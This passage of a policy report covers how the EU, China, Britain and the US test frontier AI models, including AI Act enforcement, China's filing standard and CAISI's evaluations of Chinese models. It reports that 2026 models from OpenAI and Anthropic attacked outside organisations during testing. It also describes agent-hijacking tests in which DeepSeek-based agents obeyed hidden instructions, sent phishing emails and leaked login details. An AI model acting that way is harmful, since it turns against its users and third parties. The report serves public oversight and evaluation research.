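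| Fine for selling a model without the required tests | Commission | No |

Under the Act, a developer that has done its own tests and paperwork can launch a model without the AI Office approving it or seeing it first.

Whether the Act covers models before their release is disputed because its definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (text reproduced by SpringLex). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during research and testing. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, disagrees. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, he says the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of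 a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

The Commission has a reasonable argument, because the duty to test before release would mean little if the law didn't cover unreleased models. Its 2025 guidelines also count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. But Regnier was describing an accident, and his answer wouldn't obviously cover a routine request to test a finished model a month before its launch, as AISI does with the developer's consent. Until a court or a new law settles the point, the AI Office will probably need consent for such tests too.

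### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The Act describes the developer's duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a more detailed way to meet them. It is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

Under that chapter, a developer has to use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are testing for and be able to keep the model and the company's information secure. The developer can do without them if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must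 allow for the extra uncertainty in its judgement of the risk. After release, it should give some outside evaluators free access for further testing. It has to send the AI Office a report on its tests and safeguards around the time of launch.

These rules go further than the American accord of September 2026, but both let the developer choose the evaluator. The exception for failed searches also needs monitoring, because a company might honestly fail to find anyone qualified to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, or it might set conditions that no evaluator could accept.

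Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer who represents model developers describes this as complying with the Code's chapters "another way". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and warns it to expect more requests for information.

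### Staff, contractors and scientific advisers

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. A month earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, had said the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). AFP gave a lower total of about 125 in October, which matches an undated European Commission page that may be out of date. On any of these counts, the safety team is well under half the size of AISI's technical staff. Unlike AISI, it also has to support legal cases.

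The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) treated the increase as settled, but it depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract jobs over 2027 for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes most of the people who work at AISI and CAISI. The contracts last one year and can be extended up to six, which is unlikely to attract a specialist with a permanent offer from a developer. The office has still had some success in hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that two early rounds brought in 27 technology specialists, and that the safety unit's first recruit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the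 research organisation RAND.

The AI Office can also hire contractors and consult independent experts. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other risks. The Act provides for a scientific panel, which now has 60 independent experts and recently held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the office's lead scientific adviser and supports its work on testing.

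The facilities are less advanced. A secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity is due by the end of 2026. The Commission will also pay for a separate European evaluation capacity, but doesn't expect it to be working until 2027.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The other set covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and how developers monitor models in use. The Commission did not name the developers that received this second set. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some, according to Nemko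 Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

It is unclear whether these requests were legally binding. Mondaq says they were, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises a finished AI system, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. For models, the Act lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as grounds for a fine, so a developer would be unwise to assume from the title that a reply is optional.

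The summer's accidents were the Commission's first hard case. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, reports that both companies told the Commission privately about their models' attacks on outside organisations before telling the public. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

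Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These requests may have been part of the August set, since Virkkunen said they covered the same subjects. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, because the accidents happened during testing.

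Regnier says the rules are working because companies have had to hand over information, but he has declined to give details. By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, corrective order or fine against a model developer, though four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of the companies' answers, and the public has so far learned more about these models from AISI.

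### Waiting for Mythos

European officials spent much of 2026 seeking access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest hacking model. In May, a month after AISI got the model, the Commission had been asking for weeks without success, while OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with the AI Office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. Soon afterwards the company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and talks turned to how Europe would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

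On 12 June the United States restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even to cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of June, but on 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had still not led to access.

On 10 September the Commission said that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was five months after Mythos was first announced, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and, like AISI, did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

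Companies gave all of this access voluntarily, without an order under the AI Act. Most of it went to ENISA, a cybersecurity agency that helps defend networks and doesn't judge whether developers have complied with the Act. ENISA got access to Astra soon after launch, too late for its findings to affect the release. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, so even a published result might be hard to interpret.

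From August the Commission might have been able to demand access to Mythos 5 under Article 92, though there is no public sign that it tried. Anthropic sold the model only to approved organisations, which could support an argument that it was not on the EU market. But Techzine describes Fable 5, which had returned to wide release in July, as the same model with more restrictions. If Anthropic was selling Fable 5 in Europe, the Commission could have argued that the underlying model was on the market and that Article 92 covered it with or without the restrictions.

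### Does legal power secure better testing?

The law has advantages over voluntary testing once a model is on sale. It covers companies that would never volunteer, including Meta and the more than 30 that had stayed out of informal talks. A developer can't stop cooperating if it dislikes a report. The AI Office can also ask for internal test results, which AISI and private evaluators often can't verify, and it can act on what it learns.

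Lack of expertise is a serious objection, but money and time could largely fix it. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint outside experts, so it doesn't need to employ every tester, only enough skilled staff to specify the right tests and recognise a poor one. Benifei told AFP that present staffing was nowhere near enough. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said about 35 people worked on enforcement and advised concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models. Her advice seems right, because a small office can be kept busy by 30 requests about training data and learn nothing about dangerous abilities.

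Delay will be harder to overcome. For an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission has to consult the member states, specify the access it needs and wait for the company to provide it. This process can't be as fast as AISI's report on Mythos Preview, and the developer may have released a stronger model by the time it ends. The five-month wait for Mythos is weaker evidence of this problem than it looks, because the Commission had no enforcement powers for most of that time and an American order blocked access for part of it. But an EU official told AFP anonymously that such a delay could happen again.

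A developer can also avoid European testing by keeping a model out of Europe. Withholding an ordinary commercial model would cost a lot of sales, so few companies are likely to do it for long. A company would lose far fewer sales by withholding a restricted hacking model with a few hundred approved users, and those are the models that governments most want to test. An American export order could also keep a model out of Europe, whatever the company wanted. The EU could then use its law to punish a company for selling an untested model, but not to obtain the withheld model for testing, which would put it in much the same position as Britain in September 2026.

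The Commission may also hesitate to use its powers. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The official who spoke to AFP conceded that the EU might be reluctant to use its full powers against American firms because it depends on their technology.

So far, the law has not given the EU better testing before release than Britain gets through voluntary cooperation, but it does give the EU a stronger position after release, provided the Commission uses its powers. A sensible next step would be for the Commission to evaluate one leading model already on sale in Europe under Article 92 and publish a summary. This would avoid the argument about unreleased models and let the AI Office learn how long the procedure takes before having to use it in an emergency. To get access before release,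 the Commission could ask the Code's signatories to let its experts test models alongside the outside evaluators the companies already have to use. The companies would have to agree, but the Commission could demand the same access by law after launch.

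## China and the United States: compulsory filing, and American tests of Chinese models

Unlike Britain, the United States and the European Union, China requires companies to pass a government assessment before they launch a generative AI service to the public. The assessment mainly concerns what the service writes about politics and other sensitive subjects, and it reveals little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. American testers have examined some of the same companies' models for different faults. They rarely need permission, because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights.

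### From the developer's own tests to a filing number

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a regulation in force since August 2023. More detailed security requirements give companies practical rules for following the Measures, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains. The duty covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which takes in most chatbots open to the public. There are four steps:

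1. The developer tests its own service and writes a report on the results.
2. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. The application includes the developer's test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. Officials put their own questions to the model. The provincial office goes first, and the central office can test the model again.
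4. If the officials are satisfied, the CAC registers the service and adds it to a public list.

A company that builds its service on someone else's registered model follows a shorter procedure. The CAC publishes the names of services that have passed and been registered, but not their test results.

The rules apply to services offered to the public. They do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and would not cover an accident during internal testing like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. It is also unclear how well they fit a company that only posts a model's weights for others to download.

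### Question banks and pass rates

The current national standard for these tests, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, which companies don't strictly have to follow. But its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the CAC some other way. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud company helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

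The standard lists 31 risks that a service's answers should avoid. The developer has to build three banks of test questions and update them at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
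| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The first bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so if the bank is the smallest permitted size of 2,000, the developer can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

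The third bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. The bank has to include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model must answer almost all of them.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot, Lantern. Human checkers find 930 of 1,000 answers (93%) free of listed risks, and software finds 915 of 1,000 (91.5%). Lantern refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), but it also refuses 18 of the 300 it should answer (6%), above the limit of 15. A model has to meet every pass mark, so Lantern fails. It would pass if the company got it to answer three more of those questions while still meeting the other three pass marks.

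Lantern might have failed through bad luck. By the Wilson method, 18 refusals in 300 are consistent with a true rate from about 3.8% to 9.3%. The standard makes no allowance for sampling error, so a company could draw another random sample and pass without changing the model. The CAC's own questions are therefore an important check on the company's results.

The developer has to test the model's output before any outside filter changes it. It must also check samples from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". After launch, it has to monitor what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and repeat its safety assessment after major updates. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

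### Content rules and catastrophic risks

The first group of risks in the standard covers content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism and harm to the national image. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial offences such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the 2024 document on which the standard is based, says that some of these risks are widely recognised abroad, but that the guidelines on questions about Chinese politics and history are specific to China's censored internet.

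The 31 risks don't explicitly include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A checker could count instructions for a nerve agent as a danger to national security, but the standard measures safeguards and almost nothing about capability, so it doesn't test whether the model could give instructions that work. A 90% pass mark also makes little sense for such dangers, because a single correct answer about spreading a virus could be a disaster, while one bad answer in ten about discrimination is a quality problem for the company.

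Other Chinese documents do discuss these dangers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, covers the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control. The framework is advisory, though, and sets no pass mark. In November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

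The CAC may have started with tests of content because it already had staff and rules for policing the internet. It could use the same filing process to require tests of dangerous abilities, but it would need different testers. Checking whether an answer insults a martyr takes a minute, while AISI's hacking tests can run for many hours and need specialists to interpret the results.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

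China has no single state institute like AISI. Its nearest counterpart in international meetings is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The association represents Chinese AI safety work internationally and connects the institutions doing that work in China.

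Unlike AISI, the Chinese association is a network, and its members mostly test models and publish under their own names. It has no power to demand access to a model, and the CAC, not the association, decides whether a service may launch. Members can still influence the rules as individual institutions. Tsinghua, for example, helped draft the national standard.

A loose association makes it easier for researchers to keep talking to foreigners when governments quarrel. But a foreign institute that wants to arrange a joint test, or to warn China about a dangerous model, can't be sure the association speaks for the officials who would have to act.

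### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

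The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. On average, one American model cost 35% less to run at a similar level of performance.

CAISI's security tests included agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads as it works. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the American frontier models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or passed on users' login details. When a common jailbreak was used, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

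CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated what it considered inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. The test partly measures compliance with Chinese law, because a developer that wants to register a chatbot has to train it to avoid answers the party forbids.

### Later tests of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM

In December 2025 CAISI (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, it scored 40%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. It did much better at mathematics, slightly outscoring GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

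Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The national standard calls for developers to write test questions in every language their service supports, so this difference may mean Moonshot concentrated on Chinese-speaking users. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so readers can't compare the censorship scores in the two reports.

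The next report covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have taken different exam questions. Each model *i* gets an ability score θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* gets a difficulty score δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

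*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI computes the scores that best fit all the results, then converts the models' scores to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro makes its odds of success about 14 times higher, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

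DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the finding from September 2025. CAISI published this result even though it favoured DeepSeek, which is some evidence that it was measuring honestly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its security was better than DeepSeek's, and none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most requests with an obviously criminal purpose, but it never refused when CAISI simply gave it ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws.

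### The joint test of Kimi K3

Later in July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. A warning before release is useful because nobody can recall the weights once other people have copies.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome in this test, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

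On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The average number of steps is therefore a better measure of the gap between the models, but even one success matters because anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3.

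Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. The company found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long tasks but confirmed no successes on the hardest set.

Both July reports appeared after officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. Evidently CAISI could still publish some reports on Chinese models. This selective publication probably harms its credibility more than any weakness in its methods, because outsiders see the faults it finds in Chinese models but few of the faults it finds in American ones. The reports do include some scores for American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report, for instance, shows that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench with Anthropic's filters off.

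### Are the comparisons fair?

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released only two months earlier. Its results differ from CAISI's mainly because the two used different benchmarks. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. V4 Pro also did worse on tests whose questions were not public. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs into another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. This suggests that DeepSeek's favourable results depended partly on which tests it reported, and perhaps on the model having seen similar questions in training.

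Nobody outside the government can check PortBench for errors. CAISI also chose to weight its five subjects equally. V4 Pro was nearly level with the best American models in mathematics and far behind in hacking, so a different weighting would have changed the estimate.

Another possible objection is that American testers know better how to get good results from American models than from Chinese ones. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and, for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, reproduced published scores on a set of science questions. That is good evidence against a crude mistake, but weaker evidence about long tasks, where a model may need a different budget or different tools. Small choices can matter a good deal even in short tests. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

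The comparison of safeguards has a bigger problem, which is that CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might add to its service, but tested American products with their filters on. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is fair for a business that wants to download and run a model, because the business gets no filters unless it adds them. But someone who read only the headline figures could easily mistake it for a fair comparison of two companies' chatbots.

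### How far behind are Chinese models?

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. The estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten runs on The Last Ones. Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things.

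| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |

CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2 about as good at short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. This is their most comparable measure, and their agreement makes the result more credible, even if some of their errors overlap.

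The gap is wider on simulated networks. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), takes this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong while generalising less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks, and AISI can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

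These figures also cover only the past. In June, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February. The same delay may not hold for the larger jump that Mythos Preview made in April, and Kimi K3 was still far below the strongest American models in July. The gap in months can also widen without Chinese developers slowing down, if an American company releases a much better model.

Some people measure the gap in points instead of months. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage can hide a large difference in ability when both countries' models score close to the maximum, and an average over easy questions is little help in judging whether a Chinese model could break into a bank. CAISI gave both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 96% on one set of mathematics problems, but they were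 34 points apart on PortBench.

The estimates have also changed since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months because of tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models refuse much hacking work, which would leave a copier few examples to learn from, but neither institute tested this explanation.

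Defenders can use AISI's estimate as a rough guide to how soon an ability may spread without safeguards. Cost also matters, because an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models also affects whether politicians in Washington will accept slower development at home. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown China behind over the past year without calming American fears of losing a race. She thinks people confuse frontier ability with other Chinese strengths that contribute little to it. If she is right, better measurement won't settle the argument over slowing down, though it would give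 officials a figure to defend.

### Competing for standards

A test becomes more influential when other countries adopt it, and several organisations now write rules for testing AI:

- NIST, CAISI's parent agency, publishes voluntary guidance. NIST also has an initiative on making the next generation of AI secure and able to work across different systems.
- CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, regulators start from the assumption that a company following it obeys the matching part of the law. For frontier models, the Code of Practice does a similar job.
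- China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, which oversaw GB/T 45654, links its work to the CAC's filing process.
- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes AI standards with its sister body for electrical technology. Countries take part through their national standards bodies. Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't measure what a model can do.

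ISO standards matter partly because World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards. If a government gets its own method into an ISO standard, other countries may later write that method into their laws, even if that government never lobbied them.

When other countries use a state's tests, the most obvious benefit to that state is commercial, because its companies already know how to pass while foreign rivals have to pay to learn. The state also influences what counts as a fault, so a third country that adopted either the Chinese or the American tests would adopt their political judgements too. For example, if a chatbot refused to discuss whether Taiwan should be independent, a Chinese examiner might approve, since the Chinese standard lists incitement to separatism as a risk, while an American examiner might record the refusal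 as censorship.

Technical influence is easier to share. CAISI used AISI's Inspect software for its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which benefited both institutes and left no obvious losers.

American officials say openly that they want to lead. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that his department would maintain American leadership partly by "setting the standards", and he called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Lutnick was promoting American products, but most countries have no frontier developer, so his argument applies almost as well to their reliance on American AI.

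A developing country choosing between an American and a Chinese model would do best to consider each part of a test separately. It can use CAISI's hijacking results, which concern a danger to any user, and ignore CAISI's judgement of party narratives or the CAC's judgement of martyrs if it disagrees with them. It can do this only if the testing body publishes separate scores, as CAISI did for DeepSeek. The CAC does not publish separate scores for the services it registers.

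### The US–China dialogue

The two governments began to discuss AI testing in autumn 2026. Their teams had talked about AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

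On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected China and the United States to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

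By early December neither government had announced that the exchange on testing had taken place, and there was no public sign of a shared method or joint test. The dialogue was only about ten weeks old, so this isn't strong evidence that it has failed. Wider tensions between the two countries could still damage it. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

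Each side also has reasons to hold back. A detailed hacking test shows which attacks a government knows about, and the American threshold under the June executive order is classified. Neither country is likely to give the other's officials access to an unreleased model. Chinese officials may find it hard to discuss dangerous capabilities with a country that accuses their companies of copying its models.

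Testing open-weight models could avoid most of these problems. American and Chinese testers could each download the same two models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, run an agreed set of public tests and compare scores without revealing any secrets. If the scores differed, the testers could work out whether the prompts, the tools or the computing budget had caused the difference. Each government would then have more reason to believe the other's warning that a new model was dangerous.

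## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

On 21 November 2024, officials from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, building on a statement governments had agreed at a summit in Seoul that May. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network still had the same ten members in 2026. China and India are not members.

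The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four aims in its mission statement: research, common testing methods, shared ways of interpreting results, and help for countries at all levels of development to take part. Members would share the results of their own tests "as appropriate", so each is free to share nothing. No member has to give the others access to a model or accept their findings.

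In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's institute became its coordinator. The British government's announcement attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities". Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed the renaming in a wider pattern. AISI and CAISI had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, so the old name no longer fitted two of the most prominent members. The new name suits the joint tests, which had been mainly about methods from the start.

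### How the other members built their institutes

Each government designed its own institute, and the institutes vary a good deal. France, for example, created its institute in January 2025 by bringing existing bodies together. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists Inria, a computer science institute, and LNE, a measurement laboratory, as the organisations behind it.

| Country | Host or structure | Main part in the joint tests |
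|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body | Supplied translations and reran the Japanese tests |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Reran agent tests with other models and settings |
| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Led and ran most of the language and agent tests |
| Canada | The federal industry department, with the research institute CIFAR | Translated and scored Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu |
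| France | A group of existing public bodies | Reran agent tests with a different model |
| Australia | The federal industry department, with researchers from the national science agency | Reran the Mandarin tests and ran hacking tests |
| Kenya | A permanent evaluation team | Scored Kiswahili and wrote fraud tasks |
| India | The electronics and IT ministry, with universities | None, as it is not a member |

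When they set up their institutes, none of the governments in the table gave them the power to demand a model. Few comparable figures on the institutes' sizes are public. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* puts the Canadian institute's budget at CA$50 million over five years, or CA$10 million a year.

Singapore's institute, unlike Canada's, controls almost every stage of a test. For the language tests, it chose the settings, ran the models on its own open-source Moonshot software, wrote the guide for the human markers and led the analysis. Putting one team in charge keeps the method consistent across languages, but an error by that team can affect every country's results.

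Canada's institute contributes researchers who know the languages. They corrected machine translations, scored the answers and described what went wrong in each language. They noticed problems that Singapore's team could easily have missed. There is no record of Canada running a model in any of the three joint exercises, and outsiders cannot tell whether it chose that role or lacked the means to do more.

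### The first trial: one model, three sets of scores

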